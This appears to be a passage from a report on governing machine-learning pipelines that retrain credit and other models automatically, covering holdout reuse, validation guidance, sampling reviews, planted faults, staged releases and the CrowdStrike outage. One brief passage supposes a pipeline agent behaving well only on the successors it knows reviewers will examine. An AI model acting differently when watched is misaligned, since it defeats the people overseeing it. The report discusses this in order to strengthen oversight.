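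Two methods from 2015 make a holdout last longer by revealing less about it. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions, where teams can submit entries repeatedly. It shows a team a new score only when an entry clearly beats that team's previous best. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant opens, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A lender that ran ten redesign agents, each with its own ladder, would need about ten times as many labels.

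*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the developer gets only the training result and so learns very little about the holdout. If they differ, the developer gets the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the system stops returning results. The method therefore works best for developers whose models rarely overfit. Feng and colleagues warn that such methods need either a great deal of noise or test sets too large for many medical uses.

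### How many labels a gate needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of labels that is enough for any model. Suppose a model's true accuracy is *p*, and it gets a share *p̂* of *n* independent labelled cases right. The chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than a tolerance *ε* is at most

P(|*p̂* − *p*| > *ε*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nε*²).

To keep this chance below *δ*, the tester sets the right-hand side equal to *δ* and solves for *n*:

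*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

Testing one model takes about 38,000 labels (*n* = 7.60/0.0002) for a tolerance of one percentage point (*ε* = 0.01) and an error chance of one in a thousand (*δ* = 0.001).

If the lender tests 52 models that it fixed in advance, any of the 52 measurements could be wrong. To account for this, the lender can divide *δ* by 52, which raises the requirement to about 58,000. The increase is small because *δ* is inside a logarithm.

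The number of labels required rises much more if each result shapes the next model. The first candidate's pass or fail can lead to two different second candidates, then four third candidates, and so on. Over 52 tests there are 2⁵² − 1 possible candidates, about 4.5 quadrillion. The pipeline will build only 52 of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the guarantee has to cover them all. Dividing *δ* by 2⁵² raises the requirement to about 218,000 labels. This assumes that the pipeline learns nothing about the holdout except whether each candidate passed or failed.

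Renggli and colleagues use this reasoning in their system, but with a one-sided version of the formula, which gives slightly smaller numbers. The last column of the table is calculated with another of their methods, which compares two models directly.

| Models tested on one holdout | Allowed error per possible model | Labels to measure accuracy | Labels to compare two models that differ on at most 10% of cases |
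|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001 | 38,000 | 16,000 |
| 52, fixed in advance | 0.001/52 | 58,000 | 24,000 |
| 52, each shaped by earlier results | 0.001/2⁵² | 218,000 | 90,000 |

If the lender makes 1,000 loans a week, it gets about 52,000 labels a year. It would need more than four years of loans to fill a holdout of 218,000, and it could not train on any of them while they were in the holdout. These figures apply to accuracy. The AUC depends on pairs of borrowers, so it needs a different inequality.

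#### Reducing the cost

The lender can save the most labels by comparing models directly, since cases on which two models agree don't help show which is better. Without a cap on disagreement, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 152,000 labels to measure the difference between two models to within one point. If they disagree on at most 10% of cases, a sharper inequality reduces this to 16,000. Only the cases where they disagree need labels, which saves a lot of work when people do the labelling, for example of photographs, but doesn't get the lender its labels any sooner, because it must wait to see how each loan turns out.

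Restricting feedback from the gate also reduces the number of labels needed. The lender's weekly refit follows a written procedure and does not use past gate results, so its 52 successors count as fixed in advance and need 58,000 labels. That advantage disappears if the pipeline starts each model from the last approved one, or if an agent reads past results before proposing a redesign.

Fresh labels allow more feedback. A new holdout for each of the 52 tests would take about 3 million labels, far more than reusing one holdout. Replacing the holdout only after a successor passes takes fewer labels. Until that first pass, the developer has seen only "fail" results, so there are only 52 possible candidates and a holdout of 58,000 labels is enough. If the lender waits until the fifth pass, the same calculation gives a holdout of about 112,000 labels. When most successors pass, as the lender's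 do, it can instead replace the holdout after a set number of failures.

Loosening the tolerance saves even more labels, since doubling it divides every number in the table by four. With a tolerance of two points, the largest requirement for measuring accuracy falls from 218,000 labels to about 55,000, roughly a year of loans. The group tests may need a looser tolerance anyway, because a group that makes up a tenth of borrowers supplies about 5,200 labels a year, only enough to measure one model's accuracy in that group to within 2.7 points.

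Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variation, so real errors are usually smaller. For a model that is 90% accurate, the normal approximation requires about 10,000 labels instead of 38,000. Hamm and Zhang found that strict guarantees can stop a pipeline from accepting almost any change. With 100 test cases per group, the guaranteed version of their gate accepted one change in 18,000 simulated runs.

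### Whether stricter gates produce better models

Sun and colleagues combined several of these savings in a method called REUSE. It counts only the cases where exactly one of the two models is right. If the new model is right in 60 of 90 such cases, a model only as good as the old one would do as well about once in a thousand tries. REUSE requires stronger evidence as the number of possible approval histories grows, and it reports to the developer only which candidate it approved, if any.

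The test used a language model that kept modifying a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight proposed changes per round and the same 2,000 test cases throughout. The table gives results for 30 runs.

| Rule | Changes approved per run | Approved changes with no real improvement, all runs | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
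| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE prevented the false approvals, but the final model was no better than under the simple rule. Hu and Tang reached a similar result with different methods. None of the stricter rules they tested beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. A company that cares only about its final model may therefore gain little from a strict gate.

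The lender has more to gain, because every approved successor decides real applications. In the forest experiment, nearly a fifth of the changes approved under the simple rule brought no improvement. The developers could still discard such a model without consequence, but the lender would already have used it to make a week of loans. With fewer releases, reviewers also have fewer models to examine.

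A lender that prefers a simple gate can still measure its progress on questions it didn't use for selection. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current versions on 64 such questions. This removed the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### What no gate can detect

A gate catches only the problems it measures. Suppose a successor starts to favour applicants who keep up their payments by borrowing elsewhere. The lender's records count them as good borrowers, so the successor may score higher while more customers fall into debt. Hamm and Zhang point out that a gate can also miss a change that removes one of several safeguards against the same failure, because the remaining safeguards still work and no score changes until another one fails.

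Holdout results may also not apply to new cases. The lender's newest complete labels are a year old. If it has since begun advertising to students, the holdout may contain hardly any, and a successor that misjudges students can pass every test. More labels from the old population would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to current applicants.

Careful approval policies can also fail when conditions change. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, each proposed model was worse on average than the one in service but looked better at certain times. The BAC policy approved some of these models and ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for a model that was never updated. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking of models stays reasonably constant before relying on the policy. The lender's staff could rescore last year's successors on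 each new quarter of labelled loans and suspend automatic releases if the ranking keeps changing.

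## Keeping validation independent of the pipeline

A gate applies tests but cannot determine whether they are the right ones. Banks leave that judgement to model validators, who assess models they did not build. Validators cannot review every replacement model that a fast pipeline produces, so a bank has to decide what they should examine instead, how much of the work software can do, and who is responsible for the models that nobody reviews.

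### What validators do

The best-known description of validation is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. The guidance divides validation into three parts, which the table applies to the lender's model.

| Part of validation | What a validator wants to know | What software can do every week |
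|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Whether the data, variables and method make sense for predicting default | Confirm that the design has not changed |
| Outcomes analysis | Whether borrowers defaulted as often as the model estimated | Nearly all the calculation |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still runs as designed, on the customers it was built for | Most checks of data and code |

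To assess conceptual soundness, a validator reads the developers' reasons for each choice and then tests them. One test is to change an input slightly and see how much the output changes. If an extra £1,000 of income moved an applicant's estimated risk from 4% to 9%, the model would probably be unstable.

Outcomes analysis includes back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that its developers did not use to build it. Under SR 11-7, a good score on a holdout set is not a substitute. This makes validation difficult for the lender, because its pipeline retires each model long before the outcomes of its loans are known. For models that forecast far ahead, the guidance recommends supplementing back-testing with early-warning measures that start soon after release.

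Monitoring includes checking that only approved people can change the code and that a log records every change. Validators also review overrides, the cases in which staff reject the model's answer. For example, if loan officers are usually right when they overrule the model, the model needs improvement.

#### Effective challenge

SR 11-7's guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need competence, the right incentives and influence. Even a skilled validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on lending volume, and has no influence if nobody has to respond to their reports.

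The people who use a model cannot replace validators, because they seldom object to errors that benefit them. The lender's sales managers will complain if a successor model rejects too many applicants, but probably not if it accepts too many.

The guidance suggests judging validators' influence by whether the bank has changed models because of their findings. The lender could count how many successor models, pass marks or data sources its validators changed in a year. If they changed none, either the pipeline is excellent or the validators have little effect, and planted faults (described below) can help show which.

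### What changed in the United States in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but it is much shorter and less demanding.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
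|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | Timing depends on the model and how often it changes |
| Use before validation | Possible when data are too scarce or something else prevents validation | Possible in certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Validators need enough independence to stay objective |
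| Replacing a model with an adjusted one | The adjusted model should normally outperform the original | No such test |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

Dropping the annual review makes little difference to a pipeline that replaces its model weekly, since the review would cover only one successor in 52. The old test for adjusted models would have mattered more, because the lender's non-inferiority gate does not require a successor to beat its predecessor.

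SR 26-2 also puts the rigour of a review above the organisational structure around it. This is partly a change of emphasis, because SR 11-7 already held that independence was not "an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. A bank can now more easily defend having validators and pipeline engineers in one department. However, rigour takes an outsider longer to check than an organisation chart, because they have to read the review. The new guidance still says that clear roles should address conflicting incentives between developers and validators.

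A fully automatic pipeline puts every new model into service before a person has validated it, and a bank might try to justify this under the allowance for urgent cases by arguing that drift makes each release urgent. With weekly releases, the exception would become routine. The guidance also expects a bank that uses a model before validation to tell the people affected about its limitations and to consider controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank with a retraining pipeline would do better to validate the update procedure beforehand than to claim urgency every week.

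#### How much the guidance binds

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling.

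The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, the kind the lender uses.

Generative AI produces text, code or other content, and agentic AI takes actions towards a goal. The agencies excluded both from their guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", though they still expect banks to choose suitable controls for them. The lender's decision trees are neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance would cover the same model at a large American bank. But if that bank let an agent redesign the model, as YouTube does with its recommender, the guidance would cover the credit model but not the agent.

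#### The missing request for information

In April the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December.

The OCC instead published a framework for its own examiners on 4 November. Following a presidential executive order, the OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it bases the strength of controls on the harm a failure could do rather than on the technology's sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more independent validation than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

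That framework does not create new duties for banks, as Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), points out. It also lets the frequency and independence of validation vary with how fast a system changes and whether it updates continuously. Frequent changes make independent review harder to schedule, but they also create more chances for faults to enter, so a bank should not treat speed as a reason for less independence.

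#### Critics and defenders

A critic in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 fitted large language models badly and was slowing careful adoption, but objects that the agencies removed it for these systems without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds, whereas an error can pass through several agents working in sequence with nobody clearly responsible for the result. The critic also doubts that the word "guidance" settles much, because the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, had found that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under federal law.

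The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from the open-source finance foundation FINOS, presents the exclusion as a chance for banks to influence the next rules through the request for information. That argument has weakened with each month that the request has not been issued.

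Others think that banks and examiners can manage AI risks with the means they already have. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must deal with the risks whether or not regulators publish guidance. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) holds that examiners already have some suitable tools. Examiners had begun to use their general powers by June, when regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

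For the lender, the practical difference between the two American texts is smaller than it seems from the argument. Both call for a competent person with some independence and real influence to examine the model, but neither explains how that person should handle 52 models a year.

### Canada's separate roles and the ECB's test of complexity

Canada's Guideline E-23 addresses the problem more directly by defining the developer, reviewer and approver separately. The developer designs and documents the model, the reviewer assesses it independently and makes a recommendation, and the approver, often a committee, decides whether the bank may use it.

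A pipeline trains, scores and releases the model, so it performs parts of all three roles. The lender can still keep the roles apart by separating the people who write the instructions. Engineers would write the training code, validators would write the gate's tests, and a committee that excludes both groups' managers would approve the update plan.

OSFI lists changes to a model's parameters among the events that should prompt a review. Read literally, that would require a review every week for a model that retrains weekly. But OSFI also expects banks to monitor "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model resets its own parameters, so it evidently did not mean to ban the practice.

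Firms asked how a constantly changing model could satisfy the requirement to approve changes. In September 2025, OSFI replied that they should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. Firms also complained that validating every model would be onerous, since they might have hundreds. OSFI declined to set a validation frequency, leaving it to depend on each model's risk rating. The lender's rule for free, notify and approve changes would be one way to meet these expectations, if the lender could defend its thresholds.

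Unlike the United States, Canada also applies the same principles to generative AI as to older models. If a Canadian bank's agent redesigned a credit model, the bank would therefore have to govern both the agent and the model under one guideline.

Under the European Central Bank's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, machine-learning models that set banks' capital requirements should be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. Validators can check the second condition by comparing the model with a simpler one. Suppose the lender's boosted trees have an AUC of 0.781 and a simple logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, has one of 0.774. Someone has to decide whether 0.7 points justify using a model that is much harder to explain. If retraining later narrows the gap to 0.1 points, the original justification no longer holds, even though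 every successor may have passed the gate.

The ECB's standards for validators have mattered more since October, when it began relying on banks' own control functions before letting them use materially changed models.

### Why people cannot review every successor

Consider a larger bank with 300 models that a pipeline retrains every week. That makes 15,600 successors a year. Suppose a review takes 40 hours, half the time assumed earlier for a full review, because the validators already know each model's design. The work comes to

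15,600 × 40 = 624,000 hours.

At about 1,780 working hours per person, the bank would need about 350 full-time reviewers. Even then, each successor would be a week old when its review ended, and the next one would be ready to replace it.

Reviewing a random 2% would take only about seven people. They would examine 312 successors a year, or six a week.

#### What a sample can find

A random sample can estimate how often the pipeline releases faulty models. If reviewers find faults in 10 of the 312, the estimated fault rate is 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.8%. Across the year's output, that would be roughly 270 to 900 faulty successors. If they find none, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, or about 150 successors.

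The estimate covers only faults that reviewers can recognise in 40 hours. It also needs a clear definition of a fault, because the rate means little if one reviewer counts a missing document and another counts only wrong decisions.

A sample does much less to stop a particular fault. A successor with a fault of its own has a 2% chance of selection, and its review would probably finish after it had left service. Suppose instead that a fault enters one model and every later successor inherits it. The chance that reviewers have examined at least one affected successor after *k* weeks is

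1 − 0.98^*k*,

which does not reach one half until week 35.

Faults that affect the whole bank are easier to find. If a shared data feed starts sending incomes in pence and all 300 models use it, all six of that week's reviews will examine an affected successor. A small sample is therefore reasonably good at catching common faults but poor at catching isolated ones.

The bank can give more reviews to the models that could do the most harm. For instance, it could use half of its 312 reviews on its 30 most important models. Reviewers would then see 10% of the 1,560 successors those models produce each year, and about 1.1% of the other models' successors. The bank should still select at random within each group, or it won't be able to estimate the fault rate.

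Reviewers should also choose the sample themselves, after release. If the selection were available to the pipeline in advance, an agent that had learned to satisfy reviewers could behave well only on the successors people would examine.

### Validating the pipeline itself

Most questions about conceptual soundness have the same answer every week, because the lender's 60 variables, definition of default and choice of algorithm stay fixed through 52 refits. A validator covers more by examining those choices once, together with the code that applies them at each refit, than by spending the same time on a single successor model.

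Reviewing pipelines instead of individual models also takes less work. If the bank's 300 models share ten pipelines and a full review of each pipeline takes 400 hours, reviewing all ten every year takes 4,000 hours, the work of a little over two full-time people. But any fault the validators miss may be repeated in thousands of models.

The review should cover the rules that decide when to retrain, the source of each batch of data, the gate's tests, the permissions that prevent the training code from accessing those tests, and what happens when a step fails. Reading the code will reveal some weaknesses, but a gate that looks sound in the code can still let bad models through.

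#### Planting known faults

Validators can measure this by deliberately spoiling successor models and submitting them to the gate. They know which ones are faulty, so they can count how many the gate stops. The table lists some faults the lender could plant.

| Planted fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Every estimate halved | The calibration test fails |
| Incomes in pence for one region | The data check, or the accuracy test for that region, fails |
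| Training labels that count 60 days behind as default | Estimates come out too high against the 90-day labels in the holdout, and the calibration test fails |
| A field that staff fill in only after a missed payment | The gate probably passes the model, unless it checks when each field becomes available |
| A copy of last year's model with a new version number | The gate rejects it because its training data are too old |

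The fourth fault is the most useful of these because it would raise a model's score on the lender's AUC test. After the validators see the gate pass a model with this fault, they can add a rule that every input must exist at the time of application.

The test models must never reach real applicants. Validators can run them through a copy of the gate that differs only in signing approved files with a test key, so the live server rejects those files. The engineers should not know the faults in advance, because they might write a rule for each one and leave similar faults undetected.

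Suppose the gate stops 45 of 50 planted faults. Its catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. If it also stopped 90 genuinely faulty successors during the year, about 100 must have arisen, and about 10 must have got through:

90 / 0.9 − 90 = 10.

This calculation assumes that the planted faults are as hard to catch as the real ones. Validators can check this against the sample of released models. Ten faults among 312 reviews would imply about 500 faulty releases in the year, not 10. A gap that large would mean the planted faults were too obvious, and validators could base the next round on the faults reviewers found.

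The exercise tests the staff as well as the gate. Validators can plant a fault that should produce an alert and record how long a person takes to respond. In Citigroup's case, described earlier, no one acted in time despite hundreds of alerts, and testing the software alone would not have revealed that.

### When the validator is also a model

Software could extend review to every successor. A language model can read a change to the training code, compare it with the update plan and write a report in minutes. But an agent that validates models may overlook the same things as the agent that builds them, so using separate agents may not make validation independent.

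SR 11-7 treats independence mainly as a matter of incentives. Unlike an employee, a validator agent has no bonus to protect, but its errors can still be correlated with those of the developer agent. Suppose each agent misses one fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss one fault in 100. If the validator misses half of the faults that the developer missed, both miss one in 20, which is five times as many.

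Research on language models gives good reason to expect such an overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

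Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A bank that buys its validator from a different supplier therefore gains some independence, though perhaps less than it expects.

A validator can also be biased towards work that resembles its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of similarity based on how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. When language models graded other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for how good those models were. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more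 alike as the models became more capable.

Both studies used questions and grading tasks, not the validation of credit models, and stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the effect in a bank's pipeline could be quite different. The bank can measure it by giving the same 50 planted faults to the gate and to the validator agent. If the gate misses 5 and the agent misses 10, they would both miss about one fault by chance. If they both miss four of the same faults, the agent adds much less protection than its own score suggests.

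#### Making errors less alike

Using different data is usually the best remedy, because an error in a shared feed can cause errors in any two models that use it. Besides taking their labels from the payments ledger, the lender's validators could check stated incomes against a credit bureau's records for a few hundred applicants.

Validating with methods that differ from the pipeline's helps with errors that come from the model rather than the data. Fixed rules can check that estimated risk never falls when a borrower's debts rise, and a well-written explanation can't change the result, as it could with a language model. If the bank uses a validator agent, the agent should examine the code and test results before it sees the developer agent's account of them.

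The lender's validators could maintain a simple benchmark model, such as a ten-variable logistic regression that people can read in full, and retrain it only once a year. If the benchmark usually makes the same decision as the weekly model on 92% of applications and agreement suddenly drops to 85%, a person should find out why.

SR 11-7 cautions that a difference between a model and its benchmark does not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. It also cautions banks against taking too much comfort from close agreement. For example, two models trained on the same mislabelled loans can agree because they make the same errors.

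An automated validator also has no standing within the company. SR 26-2 calls for effective challenge from people with enough influence to bring about changes, and an automated report has no influence if nobody has to read it. The lender can provide some of that influence with a rule that a serious finding blocks the release until a named human validator responds in writing. The rule would also bar the pipeline's engineers from dismissing the finding or editing the agent's instructions. When the OCC used AI to help write its framework for examiners, a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

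### Who answers for a release that nobody approved

If no person approved a model, a lender needs another way to determine who is responsible when it goes wrong. British rules attach responsibility to an area of the business, so it does not depend on who approved a particular model. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles expect a bank to give a suitable senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk.

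Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which also covers lenders that are not banks, a regulator can take action against the senior manager responsible for the area where a firm broke a rule. The regulator must show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Managers are therefore not excused because software released the model, though they are not automatically at fault for every bad replacement model.

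For an automatic pipeline, those reasonable steps would concern the system, so an investigator could ask whether the manager had insisted on an independent gate, seen the results of tests with planted faults and acted on them. A manager who knew that the gate missed a fifth of those faults and left it in place for a year would have a weak defence.

According to Morrison Foerster, banks under the OCC's examiner framework would have accountable executives, an owner for each use, and people with authority to approve a system at meaningful points in its life. The critic in American Banker proposes a harder test: whether a bank could immediately name the person, not a committee, accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

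RTS 6, the EU's algorithmic-trading rules, requires a trading firm to produce a validation report every year, assessing its algorithms, its arrangements for approving them, its continuity plans and its general compliance. The risk function draws up the report with help from technical staff, internal audit examines it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies.

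For a firm that retrains 40 algorithms every night, that report covers about 10,000 versions. Senior managers cannot assess each one, so in effect they approve the procedure. The report is much more useful if it includes measured results, such as the gate's catch rate and the fault rate in a random sample, than if it just confirms that the firm has a gate.

#### What to record for each version

None of this works unless the lender can tell which model made a decision. OSFI lists what a bank's inventory must record for each model that carries more than negligible risk. The table adapts the main items to a successor that the pipeline released by itself.

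| Entry in OSFI's inventory | What the lender would record |
|---|---|
| Version and date of release | Version number, the model file's fingerprint, and the times it entered and left service |
| Developer and owner | The team responsible for the training code, the version of that code, and the model's owner |
| Reviewer | "None", unless the successor was in the sample |
| Approver | The committee that approved the update plan, and the version of the plan |
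| Data sources | The exact batch of loans and the code that prepared it |
| Dependencies | The credit bureau, the software libraries and any other model that supplies an input |
| Approved uses and limitations | Personal loans only, with any known weak groups |
| Latest and next review | The dates for the reference model and the pipeline |
| Monitoring status | Any open alert or exception |

The lender should also keep the gate's scores, the pass marks in force at the time and the comparison with the reference model. A bank with 300 models would have 15,600 such records a year, so the pipeline has to write them automatically.

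If nobody reviewed a model, its reviewer field should say "none" so that an auditor can see how much the lender relies on its gate. Older record systems may require a name, and an engineer may have the software enter the head of validation every week, which would record 52 reviews a year that never took place.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter forwarding the old guidance to banks in its district, called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are. The lender can test its records against that standard by having a validator who has never worked on the model pick an applicant refused eight months ago, find the version used for the decision and try to reproduce the estimate. If the old data batch is gone or the software no longer runs, the lender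 won't be able to explain the refusal to the customer, no matter who is accountable for it.

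## Releasing, reversing and retiring models

A successor can pass every test in the gate and still fail in service. The holdout is a clean table of stored loans, while live applications can have missing data and come through a website that may have recently changed. Firms therefore introduce a new model in stages, so that they can restore the old one before a fault the gate missed affects many customers.

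### The order of release

A staged release usually begins with a silent run, or shadow test. The old model makes every decision while the new model scores the same applications, but no one acts on the new model's scores. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) puts this stage straight after the offline tests, because live requests come in sizes and combinations that a fixed test set does not include. The lender can also compare both models' decisions on the same live applicants.

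But a silent run cannot show what happens when the rest of the business acts on the successor's answers. For example, the program that prints loan contracts might be unable to read the answers. The next stage is therefore a canary release, in which the successor makes a small share of the real decisions.

Google's *Canarying Releases* advises comparing the old and new versions over the same hours, since comparing this week with last week also captures everything else that changed. It also advises reporting each version's metrics separately. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which can look like ordinary variation.

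If the new model does well on the small share, the operator increases the share in steps. Google suggests checking for obvious problems such as crashes in the first stage and leaving subtler measures until the share is larger. The table shows a schedule the lender might use for its 2,000 applications a week. The limits in it are invented.

| Stage | Successor's share of decisions | Length | What stops the release |
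|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | None | 2 days, about 570 applications | Any application without a score, or 3% of decisions differ from the predecessor's |
| Small share | 10% | 1 day, about 29 applications | Any crash, or any contract or payment that fails |
| Half | 50% | 1 day, about 143 applications | The same, or slow answers on more than 1% of applications |
| Full release | 100% | Until the next successor takes over | The same, with the predecessor still running silently |

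After a stop, the previous model makes every decision again and an employee gets an alert. The lender should assign each customer to one model for all their applications. Otherwise, someone refused by one model could reapply an hour later and get the other.

The ride-hailing company Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly. According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, shadow testing, which runs a new model without using its predictions, covered over 75% of the company's critical online uses, and new versions then start on a small share of traffic. If errors, response times or processor use cross a limit, the software automatically returns to the last good version. A model that responds quickly but predicts badly might not cross those limits, so Uber also monitors the predictions.

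#### Waiting for labels

Sadeghian and colleagues designed a trial that judges a successor model on labelled cases, first with 20% of the traffic and then with all of it. The wait for labels lengthens each stage. With their default settings, the two stages take 3,700 cases, 1,600 of which arrive while the system is waiting for labels. If conditions change again before the cycle ends, the system never catches up. At the lender, where labels take a year, the two stages would last more than two years, so the lender has to use signals that arrive within days.

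Disagreement with the predecessor is one such signal, but a good successor may disagree because the world has changed. When there are no labels, Sadeghian and colleagues therefore abort a trial only if the successor disagrees with the predecessor and also gives every case the same answer while the predecessor's answers still vary. If the labels have not arrived by a deadline, the predecessor stays in use. The lender can stop on disagreement alone because an employee then investigates the reason for it.

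### What staging saves

Consider a larger system, such as a payment company's fraud model, that makes a million decisions a day. A faulty successor adds one error per hundred decisions. The operators need 20,000 of its decisions to be confident that something is wrong, and then two hours to react. The number of decisions that the faulty model makes is

*D* + *s* × *V* × *R*,

where *D* is the number of decisions needed for detection, *s* is the successor's share of traffic, *V* is the number of decisions per hour (about 41,700) and *R* is the reaction time in hours.

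Both a full release and a 1% release expose 20,000 decisions before anyone detects the fault, because the evidence has to come from decisions the successor makes. A full release exposes another 83,300 during the reaction time, for a total of about 103,000 decisions and about 1,030 added errors. A 1% release exposes only another 830, for a total of about 20,800 decisions and about 210 added errors, but the fault takes two days to show instead of 29 minutes.

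A sample of 20,000 decisions is realistic for a fault this small. If the normal error rate is 20%, the rate measured over that many decisions has a standard error of about 0.28 points, so a one-point rise is clearly detectable. Uber calculated that it needed about 18,000 users to rule out, with 90% confidence, a 3% decline in a measure that averaged about 0.8.

Larger faults show much sooner, since doubling a fault's size cuts the number of decisions needed to detect it to roughly a quarter. A fault that adds ten errors per hundred decisions shows up in about 200.

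| Errors added per hundred | Successor's share | Time to detect | Decisions exposed | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 29 minutes | 103,000 | 1,030 |
| 1 | 1% | 2 days | 20,800 | 210 |
| 10 | 100% | 17 seconds | 83,500 | 8,350 |
| 10 | 1% | 29 minutes | 1,030 | 100 |

Staging prevents about 80% of the extra errors from the small fault and almost 99% of those from the large one. Reversing a release quickly can prevent many of the same errors. If the company could react in ten minutes instead of two hours, a full release with the small fault would expose only about 27,000 decisions to it.

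Staging also delays good successors. Suppose a sound successor would make one fewer error per 10,000 decisions. Holding it at 1% of decisions for two days allows about 200 errors it would have prevented, while staging a successor with the small fault prevents about 820. If all errors count equally, staging reduces total errors only when at least 19% of successors have the small fault, or 2% for the large fault. This may partly explain why Sadeghian and colleagues got better scores on most of their streams without a trial stage.

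A small share is therefore best for finding gross faults, and the gate and the silent run have to find most of the subtle ones. The lender has even less choice, because at 2,000 applications a week it would need ten weeks of full release to collect 20,000 decisions, and each successor is in service for only one week.

### Two updates that reached everyone at once

#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that watches customers' computers for attacks. The software regularly receives small files describing new behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that one of these files, released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later.

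CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this type of file listed 21, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. An automated validator checked each new file against the definition, so it also expected 21. In the tests and in earlier files, the 21st field accepted any value, and the software never had to read it. The new file required a specific value there. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

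CrowdStrike had released four earlier files of this type without trouble, and it cites those releases and its trust in the validator among its reasons for releasing the new one. A lender could come to trust its gate in the same way after fifty-one good releases, but they would provide little evidence that the gate would catch a fault none of them contained.

CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the small files, because the company classed them as content, not software. A trial group would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, since computers crashed at the next relevant message from Windows. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Ten days later,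 about 99% of the Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike has since added staged release for these files, with a waiting period after each stage.

#### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack. One of its machine-learning models scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A file lists the characteristics of a request, or features, that the model uses. To keep up with new bots, software regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network.

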